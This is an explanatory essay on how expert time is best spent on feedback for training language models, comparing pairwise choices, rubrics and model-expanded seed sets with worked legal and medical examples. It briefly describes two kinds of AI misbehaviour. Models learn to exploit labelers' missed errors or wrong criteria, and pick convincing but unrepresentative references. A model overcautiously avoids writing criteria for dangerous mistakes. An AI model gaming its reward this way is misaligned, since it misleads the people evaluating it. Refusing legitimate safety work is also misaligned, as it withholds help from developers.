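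This helps when both answers share a flaw, which an ordinary comparison can't record. The lawyer who noticed that both answers on the indemnification clause overlooked the legal fees could note the omission, and the rewritten answer could include the missing point. In human evaluations, the model trained on these steps had an Elo score (a rating computed from wins and losses) of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on plain choices and 1383 for the starting model. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers, and the 95% interval for the gap between the two trained models runs from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method would improve a frontier model.

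Reasons add little time to a judgment only if they are given in a quick form. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took about 57 seconds on average to make a judgment and another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain it aloud.

### The floor set by reading and checking

The shortest comparison times come from material that a judge can take in at a glance. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert annotators took a median of 21 to 28 seconds to compare two paintings. The times below come from different people and projects and mix medians with means, so only the broad pattern matters.

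| Material judged | Time per judgment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two paintings | 21–28 seconds | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* |
| Chat answers | 57 seconds | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Two summaries, with three comparisons per passage | 1.8 minutes | Wu and colleagues |
| Two long answers about a document | 7 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Two web-researched answers with references | 10 minutes | Nakano and colleagues |

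Let $R$ be the time to read the source material, $W$ the time to write an answer, and $J$ the time to read, check and choose between two existing answers. If the expert makes $k$ comparisons after each reading, then

$$\text{speed advantage of comparisons} = \frac{R + W}{R/k + J}$$

By this calculation, comparisons for a passage from a novel are 1.6 times as fast as demonstrations with one comparison per reading, and 2.8 times as fast with three. For whole books, Wu and colleagues report that labelers took over 12 hours to read one and over an hour more to write a summary. Even an instant choice would then make a comparison only about 8% faster than a demonstration. Three instant choices per reading would make comparisons about 3.3 times as fast, but all three would concern the same book.

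A long document therefore reduces the speed advantage of comparisons most when the answer is short. Suppose the lawyer needs two hours to read the 60-page contract, four to write a full review, and half an hour to choose between two finished ones. A demonstration then takes six hours and a comparison two and a half, so the comparison is 2.4 times as fast. If the question is only whether the client may transfer the contract to another company, the lawyer might write the answer in ten minutes and compare two answers in five. The reading still takes two hours, so the comparison is only 4% faster.

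Checking raises $J$ in the same way. If two reviews cite court decisions, the lawyer has to look up each decision, and confirming that a case supports a claim can take as long as finding a suitable case.

An expert can take less than this minimum time only by reading or checking less, which lets some errors through. Wu and colleagues kept their tasks short by having labelers judge each summary against the text it was written from rather than the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model summarized it as a proposal of marriage. The meaning is clear only from the wider chapter. Similarly, an expert who reads only a clause on page 40 of a contract can miss an error if a definition on page 3 changes the clause's effect.

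Nakano and colleagues saved time by asking labelers whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, since independently researching whether it was true would have been difficult and subjective. They found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They also warned that the procedure encourages a model to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even when these don't fairly reflect the evidence. Similarly, if a lawyer skims two reviews to save time, reinforcement learning will favour whatever errors the lawyer misses.

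## The case for rubrics as reusable instructions

A lawyer who compares two contract reviews has to check both for errors, then start again when the next two arrive. A rubric lets the lawyer do most of the checking once. For example, the lawyer works out that the client must bear its own legal fees and writes that as a criterion. A model grader can then look for that point in every later review of the same clause, whichever model wrote it.

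Supporters of rubrics also value the detail in the results. A completed rubric lists the points an answer covered, the points it missed and its errors. From a few hundred completed rubrics, a developer can see, for example, that a model's answers usually cover liability caps but rarely cover who pays the legal fees.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how models handle conversations about health, and several later projects use its data or scoring method. Language models generated most of its 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The physicians wrote most criteria for a single conversation,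 but HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 30 different texts among these 34.

The following example shows how the points combine. A patient who forgot last night's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a model what to do. The model tells the patient to take a double dose this evening and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. The first three criteria below are invented. The last is a HealthBench criterion that Agnoli, Barna and colleagues quote in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

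| Criterion | Points | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to take the next dose | 7 | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 5 | met |
| Suggests telling the clinic that monitors the treatment | 4 | unmet |
| Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose | −8 | met |

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, adopt HealthBench's formula and write it as

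$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The model's answer scores (7 + 5 − 8) / (7 + 5 + 4) = 4/16, or 0.25. Without the dangerous advice it would have scored 0.75. A single answer can fall below zero, but the average over all questions has a floor of zero.

The formula given earlier for rubric rewards also credits an answer for avoiding errors. It would give this answer 0.50 and a blank page 0.33, whereas HealthBench's formula gives a blank page 0. Both formulas rank the answers to any one question in the same order, and a developer can switch between them without asking the physician for anything new.

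In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues used the physicians' rubrics to grade a different product, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They collected summaries for 3,611 HealthBench questions. Their own coders had no clinical expertise, so they had GPT-4.1 apply the 41,180 relevant criteria, after confirming on a sample that it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agree with one another. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. Producing these figures did not require a physician to read any of the summaries. However, the physicians wrote the rubrics with a chat assistant in mind, and a search summary of about 280 words may lose points for completeness partly because of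 its format.

### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose that a rubric takes $R$ minutes of expert time and a comparison takes $c$. An expert who makes $k$ comparisons of answers to the same question spends $kc$ minutes, so the rubric uses less time once

$$k > \frac{R}{c}$$

For a rough illustration, let $R$ be 17.7 minutes, the average for clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Let $c$ be 1.92 minutes, the median for practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Then $R/c$ is 9.2, so the rubric takes less expert time in total from the tenth comparison onward. The two figures come from different professions and kinds of documents, so the true ratio for either medicine or law could be well above or below nine.

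An expert needs nine comparisons just to find the best of ten answers, by comparing the winner of each pair with the next answer. Ranking the 16 answers that Gunjal and colleagues generated for each prompt would take at least 45 comparisons, because there are 16! possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. At 1.92 minutes each, the lawyer would need at least 86 minutes, and the next round of training on that prompt would produce 16 new answers to rank.

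In a study by Shah and colleagues, clinicians wrote rubrics for a tool that turns recorded consultations into notes for the patient's record. The developers tested seven versions of the tool and generated ten notes per case with each, so one rubric could score 70 notes without further expert review. The median score rose from about 84% to about 95% when the developers updated the underlying models. From then on, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, and the rubrics could no longer distinguish between those notes.

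The break-even formula leaves out the cost of grading. At $100 an hour, the rate that Shah and colleagues assume, a comparison of 1.92 minutes costs $3.20, so a model grader that costs a few cents per answer hardly changes the break-even point. Expert time spent checking the grader matters more. Five minutes per rubric would raise the break-even point from nine comparisons to twelve. If the lawyers had to apply the rubric themselves, it would never save them time in finding the best answer. In *JudgmentBench*, they took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one answer with an existing rubric, more than twice as long as they took to compare two.

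The result also depends on how detailed the rubric is. Zheng and colleagues report that each case in their benchmark took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write and 2 to 4 to review. Those hours include writing the case as well as its 30 criteria, so they overstate the time spent on the rubric. But if a rubric did take eight hours, it would save time only after 250 comparisons.

### Why a rubric stays with its question

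A rubric can score any number of answers to its own question but rarely works for another. The lawyer's criterion "Points out that the three-month cap applies to the indemnity" is useless for a contract without a cap. Chen and colleagues call criteria that hold only within one task "task-grounded" and contrast them with criteria based on principles or professional standards, which apply more widely.

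The criterion is narrow so that the grader only has to check the answer for a part of the solution that the lawyer has already worked out and written down. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to include all the information needed to score an answer. One of their finance criteria, worth 10 points, requires a correct definition of a liquidity ratio and supplies the formula, so a grader can apply it without knowing any finance.

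To cover more questions, a criterion must leave out such facts, and the grader then has to supply them. The examples below come from HealthBench and from *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Optum AI try to make medical rubrics cheaper. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

| Where it applies | Criterion | What the grader must work out |
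|---|---|---|
| Any task | Follows the user's instructions | What a good answer to this question would contain |
| Many medical tasks | Includes the correct differential diagnoses | Which conditions could explain this patient's symptoms |
| One conversation | States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | Whether the answer makes this statement |

Like HealthBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark mixes broad and narrow criteria. About 42% of its 75,000 criteria occur in only one case, and about 60% occur in at most 20 of the 2,500 cases. The rest are common criteria on matters such as safety and clear communication. The physicians could consult a bank of 73 general criteria and relied more on common criteria for simple cases.

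### What Health-SCORE saves and what it loses

*Health-SCORE* tried to replace the narrow criteria with a short list that covers many conversations. The researchers started with the physicians' rubrics for one HealthBench theme, health data tasks, in which a model interprets material such as laboratory results and medication lists or writes a clinical note. An embedding model turned each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped criteria with similar numbers. For example, it grouped a criterion that checked for invented patient details with one that checked for invented laboratory results. The researchers then inspected the groups by hand, removed outliers and settled on a single criterion for each. The criterion for the example group was a rule against inventing or assuming clinical information that the user had not reported. The final list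 has 29 criteria.

Few conversations need all 29 criteria, so a language model rates each criterion's relevance to a new conversation from 1 to 5 and keeps the ones that score highly. It keeps 11.5 criteria on average, compared with 10.5 in the physicians' own rubrics. On held-out conversations from the health data, graded with the physicians' rubrics, GPT-5 scored 0.597 with the selected criteria in its prompt and 0.486 with all 29. A rubric written for a single question can't guide a model this way because it would give away the answer.

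Once the list exists, a new conversation needs no expert time. If the list takes $S$ minutes to prepare and a rubric for one task takes $R$, the list saves time after $S/R$ tasks. At 17.7 minutes per rubric, a list that took 80 hours would save time after about 270 conversations. As a training reward, the list also did about as well as the physicians' rubrics on health data tasks. However, the paper claims lower cost without reporting hours or prices, and physicians had already done the expensive work of writing HealthBench's rubrics. A law firm with no rubrics would first have to write enough of them to find the common patterns, or draft a list from experience and hope that it covered the important mistakes.

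The criteria on the researchers' list are less specific than the physicians' own, although the researchers describe them as highly specific too. One requires the correct diagnosis and another requires agreement with the latest clinical guidelines, without naming the diagnosis or the guidelines. The grader therefore has to repeat the physicians' work of deciding what a good answer should say about each patient. Another criterion requires the answer to provide a combination therapy. That was presumably right for the patients in the original conversations, but it would be wrong for many others, so the model that selects the criteria has to make a clinical judgment too.

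The list also omits the physicians' weights. In the training reward, every selected criterion counts for one point, positive or negative. Missing a life-threatening condition therefore lowers the reward no more than leaving the headings out of a clinical note. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect differences in severity.

For contract reviews, the lawyer could probably keep most of the savings by combining the two kinds of criteria. A shared list for indemnification clauses might require every review to state who pays legal fees, which losses the clause covers and whether a cap applies. For each new contract, the lawyer would then adjust the weights and add the correct answers, so the grader would not have to interpret the contract unaided.

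### Reward models also reuse comparisons

Comparisons are also reusable, because a reward model trained on the lawyer's choices can score any number of new answers without the lawyer. It can also score answers to questions the lawyer has never seen, which a rubric for one contract can't do. The break-even point of nine comparisons therefore applies only if an expert would otherwise judge every pair, which developers use reward models to avoid.

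For a whole project, a fairer calculation sets $T$ rubrics, one for each of $T$ questions, against the $N$ comparisons needed to train a reward model. The rubrics use less expert time if

$$TR < Nc, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{N}{T} > \frac{R}{c}$$

With the figures above, rubrics save time only if an equally good reward model would need more than nine comparisons per rubric. In 100 hours, not counting preparation, the lawyer could write about 340 rubrics or make about 3,100 comparisons. Only a training experiment can show which would produce the better model.

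Supporters of rubrics reply that people can read a rubric. A reward model stores the lawyer's preferences in its parameters, where nobody can look up why Answer B scored higher than Answer A. *JudgmentBench* broadly favours comparisons, but it concedes that rubrics let people audit each criterion, which combined preferences do not. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that a preference alone gives no grade that stays valid when the group of answers changes. An answer that beats three weak answers may lose to three strong ones, but its rubric score of 17 out of 23 stays the same if the grader is consistent.

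An expert can also edit a rubric. Suppose a court ruling makes vendors liable for legal fees under clauses like the one in the lawyer's example. The lawyer can rewrite the affected criteria and have the grader rescore every stored answer the same day. With comparisons, the lawyer would first have to find the choices that depended on legal fees, but the records don't include reasons. The developer would then have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

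Turning rubrics into comparisons is also easier than the reverse. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training write a rubric, a model scores several answers with it, and a program selects pairs with a clear gap in score. An annotator then checks each pair. *ClinAlign* (2026) starts from comparisons, and its experts did more of the work. Three physicians voted on which of two answers was better, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice, and physicians revised the draft until two of them accepted it. The 7,034 rubrics took an average of 1.34 rounds each. The drafts must often have been close to acceptable, but physicians still had to confirm reasons missing from the votes.

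Reuse also multiplies mistakes. If the lawyer marks the wrong answer in one comparison, the developer has one bad label among thousands, but a wrong criterion penalizes every answer that gets the point right, in every round of training, and a model can learn to exploit it. When independent experts reviewed the rubrics in *PRBench*, they endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. The median legal rubric in *PRBench* has 17 criteria, so on average a rubric of that length would contain about one that a second expert disputes. A reviewer can find that criterion by reading the rubric and correct it before training starts.

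## The case for small expert seed sets expanded by models

A rubric saves the lawyer from judging every answer, but someone still has to write a new one for almost every question. Supporters of expansion would have models do most of that writing too. A current model can draft thousands of contract questions, with answers and scoring criteria, and many of the drafts will be sound. Supporters therefore think the lawyer should spend time only on what the model lacks. The lawyer writes seed data, such as a few sample tasks, a page of principles or a set of good criteria, and the model generates the rest.

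The lawyer's 100 hours would produce about 340 rubrics, and if a model used each one to write 100 more, the developer would have about 34,000. Some biomedical studies already use very small seed sets. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (2025) covers 59 biomedical studies, 12 of which gave the generating model a few curated examples, typically two to five.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

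Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, set out the method that many later projects copied. They wanted GPT-3, which had only been through pretraining, to follow instructions. With their labmates they wrote 175 tasks, each consisting of an instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. A program takes eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
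2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with only a few possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes worked examples. For most tasks it writes an input and then the answer. For classification tasks it starts with the answer, because otherwise it favours one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences without any.
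4. The program discards an instruction if its wording is too close to one already in the pool. It also removes duplicate examples, examples that give different answers to the same input, and tasks that mention images or graphs. The surviving instructions join the pool, and the cycle starts again.
5. The researchers run SFT on GPT-3 with the finished set.

The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, or about 300 instructions per seed. The quality was mediocre. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and 54% of the examples had no faults.

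Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks it had not seen. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8, and GPT-3 trained on a human-made collection of similar size scored 37.9.

Data with so many errors could help because the starting model followed instructions so poorly. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop where it should. The generated examples showed it what an answer looks like, and a small number were enough for that. On the 119 tasks, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions. On 252 more practical requests, rated by people, they nearly levelled off after 16,000. Better answers still helped beyond that point. When Wang and colleagues kept the tasks but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the resulting model did 10% better.

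For *Alpaca* (2023), Stanford CRFM started with the same 175 seeds but used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. That price excludes the work of the people whose labels had been used to train text-davinci-003. These are the 52,000 examples that did worse as training data than LIMA's 1,000.

Both projects are dated because current models already follow instructions, and 175 everyday tasks would teach them little. Expanding a lawyer's or physician's seed examples is worthwhile only if they contain expertise that the generating model lacks or doesn't use.

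### Sixteen principles in place of labels

A seed can also be a set of rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles and used them, instead of human labels of harmful answers, to train an assistant at Anthropic to avoid such answers. Chen and colleagues count this among early efforts to turn unstated ideas of quality into explicit criteria.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. The model then criticizes its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After four rounds for every prompt, the researchers run SFT on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. These choices train a reward model just as the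 lawyer's comparisons would.

The 16 principles led to 182,831 comparisons about harm, more than 11,000 per principle. Yet the principles contain little detail. One calls for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", without explaining what such a person would say, so the model had to infer that from its pretraining. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles, the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers hardly changed. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied but didn't measure this.

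People also contributed far more than the 16 principles. They wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335 using some of those as examples. The reward model was trained in part on 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels because the researchers had changed their criteria since collecting them. The earlier labelers had picked the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasive ones. For the new test, the researchers told the judges to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any refusal.

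That change of mind also shows the best reason to use principles, which is that they are as easy to edit as rubrics. Bai and colleagues rewrote theirs when their assistant became too quick to accuse users, and its answers seemed to improve. A principle works well when the model understands what the expert wants but doesn't do it by default. The lawyer could write "state the client's worst-case loss first", and a model would probably apply it to any contract. But "apply the firm's usual cap" would be useless unless the model knew the cap.

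### Physicians' rubrics as models for new ones

Recent medical work expands material that is closer to real expertise. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used physicians' rubrics for about 4,000 HealthBench conversations as seed examples to help a model write rubrics for other conversations. They held out the 1,000 conversations of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, for testing.

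For each new conversation between a doctor and a patient, a search program finds the most similar seeds. It gives DeepSeek-R1 the full rubrics of the three closest conversations and 15 other relevant criteria. DeepSeek-R1 then writes criteria for the new case on HealthBench's points scale, with instructions not to copy the examples. In the main experiment, it wrote 25,020 criteria for 2,082 conversations. The researchers used these criteria as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

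| Generated rubrics used in training | Conversations per seed | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7.0 |
| about 2,000 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| about 8,000 | 2 | 33.6 |
| about 28,000 | 7 | 37.3 |

The gains are large for such a small model, but the seed set was not small. The main experiment used about two physician-written rubrics for every generated one. Even the largest run had only seven new conversations per seed, far below the 300-to-1 ratio of 2022.

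The filters removed conversations that the model in training already handled well and criteria that it usually met. Moderate filtering shortened training and left the score about the same, but keeping only the 701 hardest conversations reduced the score from 20.2 to 14.5 on a local grader's scale. The filters did not check whether the criteria were medically right, but a physician reviewed 686 criteria from 60 cases and rated 90.7% of them clinically meaningful. Model graders had disagreed on those cases, so the figure for typical cases could be higher.

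The test conversations were new, but the physicians who wrote rubrics for them were part of the same project and used the same scoring scheme. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model generalizes to unseen prompts within a shared rubric framework, not to entirely new kinds of rubrics.

The Health-SCORE list takes the opposite approach and condenses expert material. Its filter, which selects criteria for each conversation, helped the small Qwen3-8B even more than GPT-5, raising the Qwen model's score from 0.051 to 0.345. Yang and colleagues trained models with the list and also tested them on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 invented clinical scenarios with its own rubrics for safety and effectiveness. The list gave better results there than any other reward in the comparison, at both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. CSEDB is a harder test than HealthBench-Hard because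 other people wrote its scenarios and scoring rules.

### What the seeds add

A model can't learn more about the lawyer from the expanded data than the lawyer put into the seeds. Let $E$ be what the lawyer knows, $S$ the seeds and $G$ the generated data. Let $M$ be everything else that goes into the generation, including the generating model, any documents it consults and any program that checks the output. If the lawyer contributes nothing after writing the seeds, information theory guarantees that

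$$I(E; G \mid M) \;\le\; I(E; S \mid M)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, for someone who already has $M$. This is the data-processing inequality. For the lawyer, it means that 34,000 generated rubrics reveal no more about the lawyer's opinions than the original 340 did. They may still train a better model, because they apply the lawyer's approach to thousands of other contracts. But the facts about those contracts, and the judgment needed to apply the approach to them, come from $M$. Expanding seeds 300 to 1 therefore doesn't multiply the yield of the lawyer's hours by 300. It gives each item more uses and adds nothing to the information in it.

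Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the seeds' contribution fairly, by running the same generator without them and comparing the trained models. The model started at 7.2 on the local grader's scale. It reached 10.7 with rubrics that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without any examples, and 17.9 with rubrics based on the physicians' seeds. The generator alone thus accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the retrieved seeds for the other two-thirds.

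In a further experiment, the researchers built another pool of seeds with four language models and a filter that compared the results in pairs. After an equal, shorter period of training, the model scored 15.6 with these seeds and 15.3 with the physicians'. Good, varied examples clearly helped the generator, but it isn't clear that a physician had to write them. The AI-made route cost an estimated $4,000 per 1,000 criteria, against $50 for reusing the physicians' work. However, the $50 excludes the cost of creating HealthBench. At 17.7 minutes per rubric and $100 an hour, 4,000 new rubrics would cost a developer about $118,000.

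Changing the generator or the grader also changed the results, even with the same seeds. The table gives scores on the same local scale, from a starting point of 7.2. Its rows come from separate experiments, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| What the researchers varied | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown to DeepSeek-R1 | physicians' rubrics, 17.9 | none, 10.7 |
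| Model writing the rubrics from physicians' examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.3 | GPT-4.1, 10.0 |
| Model grading answers during training | Qwen3-30B, 17.9 | Qwen3-4B, the model in training, 13.6 |

The same 4,000 expert rubrics produced gains of about 14 points with one generator and about 3 with another, so a gain reported "from 4,000 seeds" also depends on the choice of generator. The model also improved without physicians' rubrics. On 200 test cases, training it to copy about 2,000 answers written by Baichuan-M2, a larger medical model, raised its score by 6.3 points. Training with the generated rubrics raised it by 11.1 points, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains runs from −1.2 to 10.5, which includes zero.

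Yang and colleagues ran a similar control for Health-SCORE. They trained models on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt without expert examples, and these models did worse than those trained on the physician-derived list. But GPT-4.1 was the weakest rubric writer in the table above, and it wrote fewer criteria per conversation, 7.8 on average against 11.5. A stronger rubric writer might have narrowed the gap.

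The older projects ran only parts of the test. Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained one model on the 175 seeds alone, which shows what expansion adds to the seeds but not what the seeds add to the generator. Bai and colleagues tried fewer principles, but they scored only the rewritten answers, not a model trained on them. For someone planning a project, the most useful missing experiment would use fewer seeds. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared about 4,000 physician rubrics with none, so their results don't show whether the lawyer's 340 would bring most of the benefit or very little.

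New information can also come from documents. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to write the instructions that existing human-written web text would answer. *Patient-Zero* (2025) generates patient records from disease statistics and medical knowledge, without using real patient records as seeds.

*CancerGUIDE* (2025) generates test cases, rather than training data, and checks each one. A model invents a patient to match a course of treatment in a cancer guideline, then works out the treatment again from the patient's details. If the two treatments differ, the program discards the case. A law firm could do something similar with its drafting manual and old contract reviews. The firm has already paid for the expert knowledge in these documents, so the lawyer's new hours could go to whatever the documents leave out.

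### Where expansion runs out

Models repeat themselves when they generate data. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote rubrics without examples, near-copies of criteria from other cases were 16 times as common as with the physicians' seeds, though still only 1.3% of the total. Stock phrases such as "Uses clear and concise language" recurred across cases. The word-overlap filter in *Self-Instruct* would catch an exact repeat but miss two tasks that pose the same problem in different words. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) tries to make the tasks more varied by having the model list topics first and then write instructions for each.

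The problem seems to grow with the size of the dataset. *Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026) compared a company's generator, which needs no seeds, with five leading models. At 200 examples the generator's output was no more varied than theirs, but at 20,000 it was 37% more varied. The company was testing its own product, so the size of the lead deserves some caution. The widening gap still suggests that a developer who asks an ordinary model for 20,000 contract questions will get far fewer than 20,000 distinct ones.

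Generated data also inherits the generator's faults. GPT-5-Chat wrote some of the least useful rubrics in the medical experiment because it tended to avoid listing dangerous mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory drug to a patient who may have internal bleeding. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its safety training, which apparently led it to treat requests for such criteria as suspicious. Good examples may not be enough to correct a generator's habits. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines how bias grows in models trained on synthetic text. The researchers generated biographies for different professions, and in one version showed the generator three human-written biographies from a balanced dataset each time.

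Errors in the seeds spread too. If the lawyer wrongly writes that a liability cap never covers legal fees, the search program will retrieve that criterion for every similar clause, and the generator will write new versions of it. The error could then appear in hundreds of rubrics, worded differently each time, which makes it much harder to remove than a single bad line.

Expansion is most limited on material the seeds don't cover. Wang, Kordi and colleagues expected their method to help most with tasks that are common in pretraining data and to be brittle on unusual ones. The medical results were similarly uneven. With about 2,000 generated rubrics, the score for emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 39.9, but the score for tasks such as reading laboratory results or writing clinical notes rose only from 0 to 6.2. The seeds included these latter tasks, but the new conversations were mostly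 ordinary consultations, so the generator probably rarely used those seeds.

Qualities that the criteria don't cover can get worse. In the same experiment, the score for completeness rose from 0.8 to 38.1, while the score for communication fell from 57.5 to 45.3. The average answer grew from about 560 tokens to nearly 2,300 during training. The generated criteria focused mostly on avoiding unsafe omissions, and the model learned to add warnings and qualifications. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize wordiness.

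For the lawyer, the gaps will mostly concern facts that are not in any public text. A generator can probably infer from general legal knowledge that a client should worry about who pays legal fees, but not that this retailer settled a dispute last year and will not accept arbitration abroad. Expanding seeds that never mention arbitration into 34,000 rubrics won't add that point. The developer could therefore have the model draft a sample of rubrics without seeds before the lawyer writes anything. The lawyer would then mark what is wrong or missing and write seeds only for those points. The unseeded drafts would also serve as the control, which would require one extra training run but no more of the lawyer's time.

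## How much information one item carries when experts err

A choice between two contract reviews provides at most one bit of information, and it provides less if the lawyer sometimes picks the worse review. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, shows how much less. If a result has two possible outcomes and one of them has probability $p$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

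A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, which is how much an observer learns by seeing the result. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

Suppose that either review is equally likely to be the better one, and that the lawyer picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Before the verdict, the developer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which review is better. Afterwards $H(e)$ bits remain, so the label carries

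$$I = 1 - H(e)$$

effective bits. Even a low error rate is expensive. A lawyer who is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53 bits per label, little more than half of what a perfect judge would provide.

### Estimating errors from disagreements

Contract reviews have no answer key, so a developer can't count the lawyer's errors directly. It can have two experts judge the same pairs and count how often they agree. If both err with probability $e$, and independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

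$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's labelers, who were well-educated contractors rather than licensed experts, agreed with each other 73% of the time. The formula gives an error rate of about 16% and 0.36 bits per label. At ten minutes per comparison, a labeler provided about 2.2 bits an hour.

| Agreement rate | Implied error rate | Effective bits per label |
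|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.15 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

These figures assume, among other things, that each answer in a pair is equally likely to win. If one answer in each pair comes from a newer model that wins 80% of the time, the developer can already guess most verdicts, and a label with a 16% error rate carries only 0.24 bits.

Ties change the result slightly. Nakano and colleagues let labelers call two answers equally good, and counted a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. If each labeler independently calls a tie on a tenth of the pairs, two labelers who both make a clear choice must agree 78% of the time to produce the overall agreement of 73%. The average label then carries about 0.40 bits, even if ties carry no information. Ties did carry some information in training, because each served as a 50% label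 that pushed the reward model to score both answers alike.

Shared errors do more damage. When two labelers fall for the same confident but wrong answer, they agree, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the agreement rate becomes $1-2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. Nakano and colleagues also found that labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the labelers' error rate was 26%, and each label carried 0.17 bits. Two such labelers would agree only 62% of the time if their errors were independent, so it would take a correlation of about 0.3 to explain the observed 73%. But the data fit equally well if errors were independent and the researchers were wrong about 15% of the time. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these two explanations, which differ by a factor of two in the information per label.

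The formula also applies the same error rate to every pair. Labelers would reach the same 73% if they were always right on 46% of the pairs and guessed at random on the others. A developer who could tell the two groups apart would get 0.46 bits per label on average, and one who couldn't would get 0.16.

### When careful experts disagree

Agreement can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, separate carelessness from differences of opinion. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer when judging carefully, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert who checks the work prefers it. If the two judge independently, they agree with probability

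$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of commercial lawyers would prefer Answer B. Two commercial lawyers picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, even if both judge carefully. The earlier formula would give them an error rate of 30%, although those "errors" are the minority opinion.

Close calls also make carelessness hard to detect. If careful lawyers would split evenly on a pair, a lawyer who tosses a coin agrees with the checker as often as one who studies both answers. On three of the four public preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a checker would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell careful annotators from careless ones reasonably well, even under optimistic assumptions. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the same annotator some pairs twice and counting how often the verdict changes.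 A developer with only one lawyer can use this check, but it won't reveal a mistake that the lawyer makes consistently.

### Second opinions and rankings

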